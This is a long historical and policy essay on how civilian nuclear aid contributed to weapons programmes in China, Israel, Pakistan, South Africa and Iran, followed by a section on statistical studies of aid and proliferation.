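Until about 1970, getting fissile material was the main obstacle for nearly every country that wanted a bomb. Enrichment required an enormous plant, so a country of modest means needed a reactor and a way to reprocess its fuel. Suppliers were most generous with reactors and least strict about inspection during those years. A reactor given in 1956 could save a recipient several years, as CIRUS probably did for India. One given in 1990 would have saved much less for a country that could develop a centrifuge in two or three years, although highly enriched uranium fuel could still save time.

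Fissile material alone was never enough to build a weapon. India separated plutonium for about eight years before it began serious work on a device, and in 1990 Iraq had access to highly enriched uranium but no finished bomb design.

Neither fissile material nor know-how held industrial countries back for long. Montgomery thinks a lack of motive did much to keep Japan, Sweden, Switzerland, Australia and West Germany from going beyond early exploration of a bomb. Civilian aid could shorten the time these countries would have needed to build one, but it made little difference to whether they did. By contrast, Libya could not make good use of what it bought, and more training or equipment would probably not have changed that.

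Civilian aid could therefore be decisive mainly for countries between these extremes, which had capable scientists and a government that might want a bomb but lacked the industry to produce fissile material alone. India in the 1950s is the clearest example. Such countries were always few, and became fewer as industry spread and centrifuges became easier to build. The strongest claims against Atoms for Peace are thus hard to sustain for the world as a whole. They remain plausible for a few recipients, which still matters because aid could have helped each of them build a nuclear arsenal.

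Kemp nevertheless sees a close connection between civilian programmes and bombs. By his count, about 80% of the states that sought weapons, or the option of having them, drew on civilian technology, experts or facilities. He leaves out the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and China, which had weapons before civilian nuclear power existed. The figure doesn't show that these states needed civilian help, since a government will use whatever people and laboratories it already has.

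Kemp's better argument is that a civilian reactor gives a weapons programme political cover. A country that can build a centrifuge plant by itself still has to explain the plant if someone finds it, and the explanation is much more convincing if the country has a reactor that needs fuel. He argues that Iran's claim to be making reactor fuel made it much harder for other governments to forbid its enrichment outright, and helped prolong the dispute for decades. On this view, a civilian reactor could remain useful to a weapons programme long after the country stopped needing plutonium from the reactor or training from its suppliers.

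## Soviet aid to China and its withdrawal

In 1955 the Soviet Union offered China a research reactor and training for peaceful use, and in 1957 it promised to help China build a bomb. The last Soviet nuclear specialists left in August 1960, and China exploded its first bomb on 16 October 1964. This history raises the questions of what each kind of aid contributed and how much a supplier can achieve by withdrawing aid.

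### The civilian offer of 1955

The men who ran the Soviet bomb programme first proposed a reactor for China in response to American aid. *Reconsidering “Eternal Brotherhood”* (Ichikawa 2019) describes an April 1954 letter from Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific leader, and Vyacheslav Malyshev, the minister in charge of the nuclear industry. They warned that the United States was drawing West European scientists into nuclear research for its own ends, and wanted the Soviet Union to do the same with its allies. They proposed giving China a cyclotron and a heavy-water reactor of up to five megawatts, but called this only a first step because the reactor would make no more than 5 grams of plutonium a day.

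In October 1954 Mao Zedong asked the visiting Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, for help with nuclear weapons. The request surprised Khrushchev, according to *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia 2012), a history based on Chinese and Russian archives. He replied that Soviet weapons already protected China and that it should spend its money on the economy, but he offered a small research reactor. On 27 April 1955 the two governments signed an agreement under which the Soviet Union would design and help build a heavy-water reactor of 6.5 to 10 megawatts and a cyclotron, supply the fuel, and train Chinese physicists and technicians. Under a separate accord, the two countries would prospect for uranium in China together, and China would sell its surplus uranium to the Soviet Union.

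China's Communist Party leadership had approved a weapons programme on 15 January 1955, two days before Moscow announced its offer, and Mao told the meeting that China could succeed even without help. Chinese officials repeatedly told the Soviet side that they mainly wanted to learn how to make material for a bomb, and got no reply. Moscow had a much clearer warning than Canada had from India.

Training was probably the most useful part of the civilian aid. In 1956 the Soviet Union and its allies founded a joint research institute at Dubna, near Moscow, where many leading Chinese physicists worked. One of them, Zhou Guangzhao, later became a deputy head of theory at China's weapons laboratory. A Soviet team under Evgeny Vorobyev also taught at the Institute of Physics in Beijing from May 1957. The institute had about 60 nuclear physicists when he arrived, and its former head recalled 6,000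 when he left two and a half years later, though that figure presumably includes technicians and other staff. China also had some senior scientists who had worked in the West. Qian Sanqiang, who ran the institute, had spent more than a decade in Paris with Frédéric and Irène Joliot-Curie, according to the Nuclear Museum.

The reactor itself contributed much less to the bomb. It started up in June 1958 at about seven megawatts, less than a fifth of the power of CIRUS. At the rate in Kurchatov's letter, it would have taken more than three years of continuous operation to make 8 kilograms of plutonium, and China had no full-scale plant to separate it. China built its first bomb from highly enriched uranium, which a research reactor cannot make. The uranium came from a plant that Moscow knew was for weapons. Civilian aid gave China skilled people and experience, whereas in India it provided the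 reactor that made the bomb material.

### What Moscow promised in 1957

On 15 October 1957 the two governments signed an agreement on new defence technology. Soviet help would now cover the whole path to a weapon. It included equipment to enrich uranium, the uranium compound needed to start the plant, missiles, the design of a test site, and a teaching model of an atomic bomb with its blueprints. A further agreement in September 1958 set 1959 or 1960 as the date for finishing the individual projects. Political scientists call help of this kind sensitive nuclear assistance and count it separately from civilian aid. (France was giving Israel similar help at about the same time.)

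The most important project was a uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou, in north-western China, that used gaseous diffusion. Operators of such a plant turn uranium into a corrosive gas, uranium hexafluoride, and pump it through porous barriers. Molecules containing uranium-235 are slightly lighter and pass through only slightly more often, so they must repeat the step many times to reach weapons grade. China began building the plant in 1958 with advice from Soviet experts, according to *The History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in China*.

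Moscow delivered a great deal of equipment, including diffusion machines and a second kind of enrichment apparatus, with 250 tons of electromagnets, which Soviet staff had removed from Kurchatov's institute. The official Chinese history does not describe these deliveries, but Ichikawa found a photograph in it of a Chinese machine that closely resembles the Soviet diffusion model. Soviet experts also helped design a production line for lithium deuteride, a fuel for thermonuclear weapons.

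Counts of the Soviet specialists differ because they cover different groups. The lowest, 233, covers those who worked on the design and construction of nuclear plants between July 1955 and the end of 1959. Russian sources give 640 for the whole nuclear programme, while a former Chinese vice-minister remembered more than 1,000 in his ministry alone. In 1958, the busiest year on record, the Soviet Union sent 111 nuclear experts and 43 geologists. About 260 Chinese received training in nuclear engineering and design.

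Khrushchev exaggerated when he later said that he had kept no secrets from China. In the summer of 1958, three Soviet weapons designers lectured in China on how an atomic bomb worked and how to assemble one. They could discuss only a 1951 design, and each could cover only the part he was responsible for. Other advisers had no clear instructions about what was secret and were so afraid of punishment that they repeated what the Chinese had already read in newspapers. The Chinese scholars Liu Yangqiong and Liu Jifeng found that Moscow did not share its advanced technology for the diffusion plant or its barriers. Their finding is compatible with Ichikawa's evidence if Moscow sent finished machines without teaching the Chinese how to make their most difficult part.

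### Why Khrushchev helped and then refused

Shen and Xia think Khrushchev traded nuclear technology for political support. In June 1957 he had narrowly defeated rivals who tried to remove him. He sent a colleague to China to ask for Mao's backing and got it. Within weeks, the Soviet Union went from asking for patience to offering to negotiate. Among earlier historians, Victor Gobarev thought Khrushchev sincerely believed in world revolution and saw China as his most important ally, while John Lewis and Xue Litai thought Moscow had pledged aid to get Chinese uranium ore. Shen and Xia doubt the uranium explanation because in 1956 the Soviet Union proposed to give up its share in the mines. The political explanation best fits the timing in 1957, but it doesn't account for the earlier enthusiasm of Kurchatov and his colleagues, who wrote in a second letter that it would have "great political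 significance" for uranium-producing allies to join the atomic powers.

In return for Soviet aid, China publicly supported Moscow's disarmament proposals until the late 1950s, according to the Wilson Center's *Sino-Soviet Nuclear Relations*. But in 1958 China did not answer Moscow's request to back a nuclear test ban. That summer it shelled Jinmen, an island held by the rival Chinese government on Taiwan, without consulting Moscow. Khrushchev had to publicly offer China nuclear protection, and he feared that Mao would draw him into a war with the United States. China then stalled for months before handing over a captured American missile that Soviet engineers wanted to study, and a crucial part was missing.

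The promised bomb model was packed by then. According to a Russian account, it sat under guard in sealed railway wagons for about half a year while nobody gave the order to send it. Soviet officials asked the Chinese to build a special storeroom for it and then objected that the storeroom was insecure.

Soviet leaders formally refused to give China the bomb design in a letter of 20 June 1959, published by the Wilson Center Digital Archive as *Letter from the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Central Committee* (1959). They explained that if Western governments learned of the transfer, it could wreck the Geneva talks on a test ban. They put off a decision for about two years and proposed that Soviet experts meanwhile concentrate on helping China produce fissile material. If they wanted to prevent a Chinese bomb, they should have withheld help with the material rather than the design, because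 the material is the costlier part of a bomb programme.

Shen and Xia read the refusal as a warning, since Moscow went on selling China warships and other missiles. But relations kept getting worse, and in the summer of 1960 Khrushchev recalled the specialists. Those installing equipment at Lanzhou left on 8 July, and by 23 August all the nuclear specialists had gone. They took important blueprints, although some left documents for their Chinese colleagues. According to The China Project's *The story of China’s first atomic bomb*, Chinese teams also pieced together documents that the Soviets had shredded.

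### From the withdrawal to the test

The Soviet Union had agreed to help with 30 nuclear industrial projects, and in September 1960 only nine were complete. Nine others had to shut down for lack of Soviet equipment and materials. But the unfinished work was spread unevenly, and China was lucky in what it had. The official Chinese history, which the American government's translation service published in part as *Selections From 'China Today* (JPRS, 1988), gives the position in some detail:

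| Part of the programme | Position in August 1960 | What China did next |
|---|---|---|
| Lanzhou enrichment plant | Basically complete, with most of its equipment | Started it up and made weapons-grade uranium in January 1964 |
| Uranium hexafluoride for Lanzhou | Promised but not supplied | Made it in a small improvised plant from December 1960 |
| Plutonium production reactor | Foundations dug and concrete base poured | Halted work, then resumed it |
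| Reprocessing plant | Process not yet chosen | Built it later |
| Bomb design | Soviet lectures but no model or blueprints | Finished a preliminary theoretical design in March 1963 |

Chinese leaders put their people and money into the uranium route. Their most urgent problem was the lack of uranium hexafluoride, which the Lanzhou plant needed to run. Two institutes built simple workshops for the chemical steps, one of them in three months, while the proper factory was still being built. Their staff called this "riding a donkey in search of a horse".

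Nobody on the Chinese side at Lanzhou had ever run a diffusion plant. The operators had to treat kilometres of pipe so that the gas would not corrode it, write their own procedures and practise for accidents. They began trial treatment in December 1961 and produced their first weapons-grade uranium on 14 January 1964. They did this during and after the famine in which tens of millions of people starved, which followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao's forced industrialisation drive.

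Weapons designers worked at the same time, testing explosives on a firing range near Beijing borrowed from the army. They finished their theoretical design ten months before Lanzhou produced any weapons-grade uranium, and China tested the bomb nine months after Lanzhou produced it. The Soviet refusal to supply a bomb model therefore probably delayed China only slightly. With a model and blueprints, its engineers might have prepared the other components sooner, but they would still have had to wait for Lanzhou's uranium.

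Soviet design help could also mislead. After the atomic bomb, Chinese physicists began work on a hydrogen bomb using a Soviet "layer-cake" design, which alternates layers of fissile material and thermonuclear fuel. Zhang (2024), in *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb*, reports that after about a year they decided it could not lead to a true hydrogen bomb, though colleagues were still trying it in 1965. China succeeded with a different principle in December 1966, sooner after its first atomic test than any earlier nuclear power. Zhang says that China did this without foreign help, which is fair for the design, but the Soviet Union had helped with the lithium deuteride production line.

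### How much time the aid saved

Estimates of the Soviet contribution differ partly along national lines. The official Chinese history stresses self-reliance after Moscow broke its promises. Soviet leaders and scientists claimed to have shortened the Chinese programme by at least 15 years, according to *China's Nuclear Programme*, which rejects the claim because Moscow failed to deliver some items and was vague about others. Lewis and Xue took a middle position in *China Builds the Bomb* (1988). According to the Publishers Weekly review, they found that Soviet help was critical at the start but the Chinese did most of the work alone. Ichikawa thinks historians have believed the self-reliance story too readily. Shen and Xia conclude that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the Soviet agreements, and that no other country would have given it such aid.

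Shen and Xia's conclusion is hard to dispute, because the 1964 bomb depended on Lanzhou. How much longer China would have taken alone is much less certain. A fifteen-year delay would have put its first test in 1979. But according to Zhang's *China’s Fissile Material Production and Stocks*, China was producing plutonium by 1966 from a reactor that had been little more than a concrete base when the Soviet experts left. Even allowing for the Soviet training its engineers had received, China would hardly have needed until 1979 to test a bomb.

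The French uranium-235 plant offers a rough comparison for Lanzhou. In May 1965 Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, told colleagues that it would not be in production until 1969, five years after China's. France was far more industrialised, but it already had plutonium bombs and may have felt less hurry. Without Soviet help, China would have had to develop diffusion from a much weaker base or put everything into plutonium. A reasonable guess is that Soviet aid saved China about five years, and it could have saved more. Most of that saving came from the military aid. Civilian training alone might have saved a year or two, because China would otherwise have had to train people more slowly.

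The withdrawal probably delayed China's bomb by one to three years, which is less time than the aid had saved. According to the Soviet letter of June 1959, Soviet experts in China thought it would take at least two more years to produce fissile material, so mid-1961 was the earliest likely date. The Lanzhou plant reached weapons grade about two and a half years after that. The delay may have been longer than this gap, because the Soviet leaders, who were arguing that China did not yet need the bomb design, had some reason to overstate the time. But large plants seldom start on schedule, and the famine would have slowed this one anyway, so the withdrawal may account for only part of the gap.

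### Why stopping did not work

The effect of the Soviet withdrawal depended heavily on its timing. Moscow abandoned both production lines in the same summer, when the uranium line was almost complete and the plutonium line had barely begun. China had weapons-grade uranium within three and a half years but waited about six years for plutonium, partly because it chose to suspend work on the reactor to concentrate on the Lanzhou uranium plant. Even so, if Khrushchev had stopped aid in early 1958, before the main equipment arrived, China would have faced something like the longer delay on both lines.

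The refusal also gave Chinese leaders a grievance they could use. They code-named the first bomb 596, after the year and month of the Soviet letter, and in July 1959 Zhou told the officials in charge to start again on their own. He allowed eight years for the work, and they needed just over five. But the programme predated this anger. Mao had wanted a bomb since at least 1955, and in October 1956 Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who directed weapons research, said that China would build missiles with or without Soviet aid. The withdrawal forced China to rely on itself, which its leaders had already considered doing.

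Moscow also lost its influence by withdrawing aid. Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at the Soviet embassy in Beijing, later called the refusal to supply the bomb model a blunder because it came too late to stop the programme and left the Soviet Union with no leverage. Moscow could threaten to end deliveries while they continued, but after August 1960 it had nothing left to withhold that China could not make for itself within a few years.

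## What civilian aid contributed in Israel, Pakistan, South Africa and Iran

Israel, Pakistan and South Africa received civilian aid under Atoms for Peace and later built nuclear weapons. Iran also received aid, and in 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. India made its bomb material in a reactor given for research, but these four countries mostly got theirs from other sources. Israel bought a French reactor complex intended for weapons, while Pakistan, South Africa and Iran built enrichment plants that no supplier had offered as aid. Civilian aid still helped them less directly, and Israel used one civilian import directly in its weapons programme.

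### Israel: a small American reactor and the Dimona complex

Israel signed its Atoms for Peace agreement on 12 July 1955, the second country to do so, after Turkey. It promised to maintain safeguards itself on the uranium it leased and the equipment it bought (United Nations, 1955). According to the National Security Archive's *Before Dimona*, Prime Minister Moshe Sharett found no fault in the agreement, writing in his diary that it left Israel free to deal with other powers and required only that Israel not misuse the American reactor.

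Israeli scientists at first hoped to use the American offer to obtain plutonium. A letter by the physicist Amos de-Shalit describes a plan to surround the reactor's core with Israeli natural uranium, which would absorb neutrons and yield 8 grams of plutonium a month. Collecting 8 kilograms at that rate would have taken 83 years, but the scientists wanted the plutonium to practise separating it. American officials told them the programme did not allow any plutonium production.

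In 1956 Ernst David Bergmann, chairman of Israel's Atomic Energy Commission, asked the United States for 10 tons of heavy water for a 10-megawatt natural-uranium reactor. If the reactor ran as often as estimates for India's CIRUS reactor assume, it would have made a significant quantity of plutonium every three to five years. Cohen and Burr recount in *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (2015) that the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission insisted on a new agreement with stricter safeguards because of the reactor's "plutonium production capabilities". Israel dropped the request. Yet earlier that year the U.S. commission had approved heavy water for CIRUS, which was four times as powerful, in return for little more than a promise.

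By then Israel had another option in France. Shimon Peres, director general of the defence ministry, was looking for a foreign supplier that would sell a complete package suited to weapons. In October 1957 France agreed to provide a large plutonium-producing reactor, which Israel built near Dimona in the Negev desert. Israel bought an underground reprocessing plant separately from the French company Saint-Gobain, which kept working after President de Gaulle ended the French government's involvement in 1960, according to the Jewish Virtual Library. Francis Perrin, France's former high commissioner for atomic energy, later confirmed that the complex was for weapons from the start. In February 1967 Israeli sources told the American embassy that the reprocessing plant was finished or nearly finished, according to *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*, from the James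 Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies.

Dimona's heavy water was different because its supplier sold it for peaceful use. Norway agreed in February 1959 to provide 20 tons, shipped from surplus British stock. Israel had wanted it without safeguards but gave in when the Norwegian foreign ministry insisted on a peaceful-use promise and a right to inspect. Norway inspected the water only once, in 1961, before the reactor had started. The sale is Israel's closest parallel to CIRUS. The only available producer outside the United States was Norwegian, so if the two countries had agreed on strict terms and enforced them, Israel would have had to find another source of heavy water or a different kind of reactor.

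In 1957 Israel returned to the modest American offer and took a small pool-type reactor, which started at Nahal Soreq in June 1960. (Cohen and Burr give its power as one megawatt, other sources as five.) The reactor came under IAEA safeguards in the mid-1960s and was useless for making bomb material. According to Cohen and Burr, Israel planned to use it as "camouflage" for Dimona.

The camouflage worked at least once, in April 1958, when Bergmann mentioned plans for an "experimental reactor" to an American diplomat and analysts in Washington assumed he meant Soreq. Cohen and Burr think American pressure on France and Norway might have ended the Dimona project if Washington had discovered it a year or two sooner. If so, the American reactor may have helped Israel considerably just by existing. But American officials also lost clues that had nothing to do with Soreq. In June 1959 Norway told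 them about the heavy water sale, but a memorandum about it did not reach senior officials until December 1960.

The Soreq project also helped to expose Dimona. In July 1960 an employee of the American company building the Soreq reactor told the American embassy that French staff were working on a much larger reactor near Beersheba. He had heard about it from an Israeli oil executive. Cohen and Burr know of no earlier American reference to Dimona. According to their *Kennedy, Dimona and the Nuclear Proliferation Problem*, Israel invited American scientists who had inspected Soreq to visit Dimona as well in September 1962. Neither the tip nor the visits stopped work at Dimona, and Israel is generally thought to have had a usable weapon by 1967. It would probably have had one at about the same time without any American aid.

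### Pakistan: two inspected reactors and a stolen centrifuge

The United States supplied Pakistan with PARR-1, a five-megawatt research reactor near Islamabad that started in 1965. Its core held only a few kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Canada sold Pakistan a much larger reactor, the Karachi power station KANUPP, which used natural uranium and heavy water and started in 1971. Both reactors were under IAEA safeguards.

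KANUPP was the greater risk. In a good year it could make tens of kilograms of plutonium, several times a significant quantity, although plutonium from power reactor fuel is normally less suitable for weapons. To use it, Pakistan would have needed to get the fuel past the inspectors and reprocess it. France had agreed to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant but backed out in 1978 under American pressure. In 1981 the IAEA told its board that it could no longer be sure of detecting a diversion at KANUPP, because Pakistan had started making its own fuel. Pakistan later accepted more surveillance, and no one has shown that it took plutonium from the reactor.

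Pakistan got its first weapons material from centrifuges. A. Q. Khan, who had studied in Europe, went to work in 1972 for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German company that enriches uranium for power stations. His job gave him access to centrifuge designs. At the end of 1975 he returned to Pakistan with copies of them and knowledge of which firms made the parts, and in 1976 he began setting up what became the enrichment plant at Kahuta. By the mid-1980s Pakistan could produce highly enriched uranium, and in May 1998 it tested nuclear weapons.

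Urenco was a civilian business, but nobody had offered its technology to Pakistan as aid. Stricter terms for PARR-1 or KANUPP would not have kept Khan from the drawings, though better security at his employer might have.

Khan then became a supplier. He had bought many parts openly from European firms, because export controls covered complete centrifuges better than their components, and he used the same contacts to sell to other governments. Iran began buying drawings and parts in 1987, North Korea received centrifuges in the 1990s, and Libya ordered an entire plant and a bomb design. In October 2003 German and Italian authorities diverted a ship carrying Malaysian-made parts to Libya. Libya gave up its programme that December, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. The network was a far more direct route to weapons technology than civilian aid was, and no inspectors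 or foreign engineers watched how its customers used what they bought.

Still, A. Q. Khan's centrifuges were only part of the Pakistani programme. The Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission, led by the Argonne-trained engineer Munir Ahmad Khan (no relation), found and mined uranium, turned it into the gas that centrifuges use and developed a bomb design. The commission had received the American and Canadian aid, and its staff's civilian experience probably saved time.

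IAEA aid may also have helped Pakistan obtain uranium for its weapons. The political scientists Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow report a former IAEA inspector's claim that this uranium came from sources the agency had helped to find. If he is right, the aid is directly linked to the weapons, because Kahuta needed uranium to enrich. But a significant quantity of 90% HEU requires only about six tonnes of natural uranium, assuming that 0.3% of the waste is uranium-235. Pakistan might have found that much without help or bought it secretly. We also can't tell from one person's claim how much of the uranium came from those sources.

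KANUPP contributed more to Pakistan's weapons program after Canada stopped helping. Canada cut off fuel, heavy water and spare parts in 1976, when Pakistan would not accept full-scope safeguards. Pakistani engineers learned to make the fuel and keep the plant going, though it often ran badly. Their experience was useful for the heavy-water reactor Pakistan later built at Khushab, which started in 1998 and makes plutonium for weapons without inspection. Canada's refusal was reasonable and kept Pakistan from getting more Canadian technology, but it also encouraged Pakistan to develop skills it might otherwise have left to its supplier.

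### South Africa: SAFARI-1 and a homegrown enrichment plant

South Africa was an attractive partner for the United States because it mined large amounts of uranium, some of which went into American and British weapons. In 1957 the Eisenhower administration signed an agreement with South Africa and offered it a research reactor, SAFARI-1, and highly enriched uranium fuel (*Atomic Bond*, 2024). The reactor started in 1965 at Pelindaba, near Pretoria.

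*Atomic Bond* observes that South Africa had the bomb two decades after the agreement. But its weapons did not use material from the SAFARI-1 reactor. At the rate the National Academies give, a 20-megawatt reactor like SAFARI-1 running on weapons-grade fuel would make less than 50 grams of plutonium a year, so South Africa would have needed at least 160 years to collect one significant quantity. The American fuel was a more serious danger, but it was under safeguards, and no evidence has emerged that South Africa diverted it.

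The highly enriched uranium (HEU) for South Africa's bombs came from the Y-Plant, an enrichment plant next to Pelindaba that used a process South Africa had developed itself. A mixture of uranium hexafluoride and hydrogen swirled at high speed through fixed tubes, and the heavier molecules moved outward. The process needed no fast-spinning rotors, but it used a great deal of electricity. The plant produced its first HEU in 1978, and South Africa later built six bombs, which it dismantled before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Critics noted that the process resembled a West German one and that the two countries' enrichment companies had been in contact, so it was perhaps less independent than South Africa said.

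Training is the best case for an American contribution, since Argonne alumni ran both the Atomic Energy Board and the corporation that built the Y-Plant. A. J. A. Roux, who led the nuclear programme, publicly gave American training much of the credit for its progress. He had reason to be generous, because South Africa still wanted American fuel, but his account is plausible because South Africa was a small country starting a nuclear industry. Fuhrmann, in *Iran's Nuclear Program*, also counts this training as aid that ended up helping nuclear weapons spread.

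In 1971 South Africa began research on nuclear explosives, which it described as a study of peaceful explosions for mining. Its enrichment plant, the Y-Plant, also had a civilian justification, which American policy strengthened. In 1976 the United States stopped supplying fuel for the SAFARI-1 reactor because South Africa refused to accept safeguards on all its nuclear facilities. The Y-Plant then began making 45% enriched fuel for the reactor, as well as material for bombs. After South Africa gave up its weapons, SAFARI-1 ran for years on highly enriched uranium recovered from them.

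### Iran: the Tehran reactor as a reason to enrich

The United States signed a nuclear agreement with Iran in 1957 and helped its nuclear programme until the 1979 revolution. It supplied the five-megawatt Tehran Research Reactor, which started in 1967, along with HEU fuel and "hot cells", shielded rooms for handling radioactive material by remote control. It also trained Iranians, including several dozen in a special course that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) set up in the mid-1970s and Iran paid for. Ali Akbar Salehi, who completed a doctorate at MIT in 1977, later ran Iran's atomic energy organisation during much of the dispute over its uranium enrichment.

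Fuhrmann notes that from 1988 to 1992 Iran secretly separated plutonium from fuel pellets it had irradiated in the Tehran reactor. This is the one documented material link between the civilian aid and suspicious work. Iran separated far less than a gram, so it gained practice but no useful stock. Fuhrmann is right that the aid supported sensitive research, but Iran's later ability to make bomb material came almost entirely from centrifuges, whose designs it bought from Khan.

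Other suppliers replaced the United States after 1979. Argentina redesigned the Tehran reactor's core to use uranium enriched to just under 20% and delivered about 116 kilograms of it in 1993. China supplied small research reactors and natural uranium, some of which Iran did not report to the IAEA. Russia finished a power station at Bushehr that German companies had started before the revolution. Russia also supplied the station's fuel and agreed to take the used fuel back, which gave Iran less reason to enrich uranium or separate plutonium for the station.

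The Tehran reactor became politically important when its Argentine fuel began to run out. Iran asked the IAEA in 2009 to help it buy more. The United States, France and Russia proposed that Iran send most of its low-enriched uranium abroad in exchange for finished reactor fuel. The deal collapsed over its timing and guarantees, and in February 2010 Iran began enriching uranium to nearly 20%, saying it needed the uranium for the reactor, which made medical isotopes.

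Iran did need fuel, and it learned to make fuel plates that worked in the reactor. But by early 2014 it had produced roughly 300 kilograms of uranium at this level, more than twice what Argentina had supplied for over fifteen years of operation. The reactor could not have made enough plutonium for a bomb even in decades, but its need for fuel gave Iran a reason to take most of the steps towards weapons-grade uranium. The earlier switch away from HEU limited the damage, because if the reactor had still used its original American fuel, Iran could have given the same reason for enriching to 93%.

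The 2015 nuclear agreement limited Iranian enrichment to 3.67% and provided for foreign fuel for the Tehran reactor. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and in 2021 Iran resumed enriching to 20% and then went to 60%. That year it also made small amounts of uranium metal, saying it needed the metal for an improved reactor fuel. The uranium-silicon fuel developed to replace highly enriched uranium does require metal, but so do bombs. Britain, France and Germany saw no credible civilian need for Iran to make it.

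Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, destroying or badly damaging the enrichment plants known to inspectors. Iran had declared another plant, at Isfahan, the day before the attack began. The IAEA has never inspected it and does not know exactly where it is, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Before the strikes, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%. If all of it were enriched to 60%, it would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency can no longer establish the stock's size or location.

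A second American and Israeli attack began on 28 February 2026 and led to a longer war, but it did not fundamentally change the state of the nuclear programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026). In June the two governments agreed on a memorandum that ended the fighting and allowed 60 days for nuclear talks. It called on Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). The talks stalled. On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the United Nations Security Council for not meeting its safeguards obligations, but Russia and China can veto any action there, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) points out.

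On 12 November President Donald Trump said the United States did not need a deal with Iran. The next day the IAEA reported regular vehicle traffic at the Isfahan tunnels where Iran is believed to keep its uranium enriched to 20% and 60%, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). Nobody outside Iran can say with confidence how quickly it could now build a nuclear weapon.

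Civilian aid to Saudi Arabia may also make a nuclear settlement with Iran harder to reach. The Arms Control Association's *The Saudi Nuclear Deal Makes Solving the Iranian Nuclear Challenge Much Harder* (2026) objects that a pending American agreement with Saudi Arabia does not require the wider inspections that Washington demands of Iran. Iran has long said it will not accept restrictions that apply only to itself.

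The table lists each kind of civilian aid separately because some countries received several kinds, with different effects. Iran is not known to have built a weapon, so its entry shows how aid is linked to its ability to build one.

| Recipient | Civilian aid | Best-supported link |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | American reactor at Soreq | Indirect, through cover |
| Israel | Norwegian heavy water | Direct material link |
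| Pakistan | PARR-1, KANUPP and training | Indirect, through skills |
| Pakistan | IAEA help in finding uranium | Direct material link, if the former inspector is right |
| South Africa | SAFARI-1 and its American fuel | Little link, apart from some cover for enrichment |
| South Africa | American training | Indirect, through skills |
| Iran | Tehran reactor, hot cells and training | Indirect, through skills and especially cover; tiny amounts of plutonium |
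| Iran | Russian power station at Bushehr | Little link |

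## The statistical evidence on civilian aid and weapons programmes

Since the 2000s, political scientists have compared most of the world's countries over about fifty years to test whether recipients of civilian nuclear aid were generally more likely to seek weapons than similar countries without it. The history of one country can show that a reactor or a training course helped its weapons programme, but it can't answer that broader question. The results of these studies seem to conflict. Matthew Fuhrmann of Texas A&M University found that even apparently harmless nuclear aid raised the risk of a weapons programme, while Nicholas Miller of Dartmouth College found no clear effect from nuclear power programmes. This is partly because they measured different things. The rest of the conflict is harder to resolve because so few countries have ever tried to build a bomb.

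### How the studies work

Researchers usually build a table with one row for each country in each year. The row for Pakistan in 1971 might record how much nuclear aid Pakistan had received, its income and industry, whether it had a long-standing rival, and whether it had an ally with nuclear weapons. The last column holds a 1 if Pakistan started a weapons programme the following year and a 0 if it did not. The researchers then estimate how the odds of a 1 change with aid when everything else in the row stays the same. A simple version of the model is:

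log odds of a start = a + (b × aid) + (c × threat) + (d × industry)

If b is zero, aid makes no difference. Raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power b gives the odds ratio, the number the odds are multiplied by with one more unit of aid. For events this rare, odds and probabilities are almost equal, so an odds ratio of 2 means roughly twice the risk.

The model controls for threat and industry because they can create a false link between civilian aid and weapons programmes. A country with steel mills and a large electricity grid is better able to build both a nuclear power station and a bomb. A researcher who left industry out would mistake some of its effect for an effect of the power station.

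It is extremely rare for a country to start a nuclear weapons programme. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Miller analysed 6,198 rows covering 1954 to 2000, and his percentages imply only about 15 programme starts, or one for every 413 rows. The data provide less evidence than the number of rows suggests, because nearly all the rows record no start, and a researcher learns little more from forty rows for Denmark than from one. Miller partly allowed for this by not treating a country's rows as independent.

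Researchers also have to decide when a country started pursuing weapons. Miller used a list by the political scientist Christopher Way, who counts a country as pursuing weapons once it takes a serious step, such as a cabinet-level decision or work on technology that has no other use. Way puts Yugoslavia in a separate category for countries that only considered a bomb. Yet in 1974 Tito ordered his scientists to build one, which seems to meet the stricter test. Other researchers have made their own lists, with different countries and dates.

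### Fuhrmann's nuclear cooperation agreements

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) measured civilian aid by counting nuclear cooperation agreements, in which one state promises another nuclear supplies, training or research for peaceful purposes. He covered more than 2,000 agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received such aid were more likely to start a weapons programme and to get a bomb. The link held even for aid that suppliers considered harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research or power reactors.

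The proposed explanation is that aid makes a weapons programme cheaper if a dangerous neighbour later appears. Fuhrmann therefore expected aid to matter most in countries that faced security threats, and he found that it did. Researchers usually test such an idea by adding a term to the model:

log odds of a start = a + (b × aid) + (c × threat) + (f × aid × threat)

The effect of one more agreement is now b + (f × threat), so if f is positive, an agreement carries more risk in a more threatened country. An agreement with Pakistan, which has fought several wars with India, would then be more dangerous than the same agreement with Denmark.

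This finding fits Fuhrmann's explanation, but there is a rival one. Threatened governments have the strongest reason to seek civilian aid because they already want a bomb. If many did so, the data would show the same pattern even if the aid had contributed nothing.

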